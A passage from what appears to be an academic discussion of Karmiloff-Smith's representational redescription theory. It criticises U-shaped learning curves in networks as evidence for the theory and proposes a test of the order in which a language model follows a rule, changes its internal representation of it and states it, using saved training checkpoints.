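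Briskey and colleagues treat the number and specialisation of the units as a measure of how far the knowledge has developed. This separates representation from performance, which is very difficult to do in children. But a larger and more specialised network may still be able to use its knowledge only to produce verbs. Errors also prompted the changes in this network. A U-shaped curve can therefore arise without the kind of access to knowledge that redescription should provide.

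The absence of a curve also proves little. Briskey and colleagues cite Cheung and Wong, who found no dip when children balanced blocks and argued that the theory doesn't depend on one. A better test would be the order in which abilities appear. Developers could remove explanations of a rule from the training text and test the copies of the model that they often save throughout training. They could record when the model first follows the rule reliably, when changing its internal representation of the rule first affects several tasks, and when it can first state the rule. Karmiloff-Smith's account predicts this order, with the model still able to use the original routine at the end. If all three appeared together, or if the model could state the rule before it reliably followed it, the account would not fit that model.
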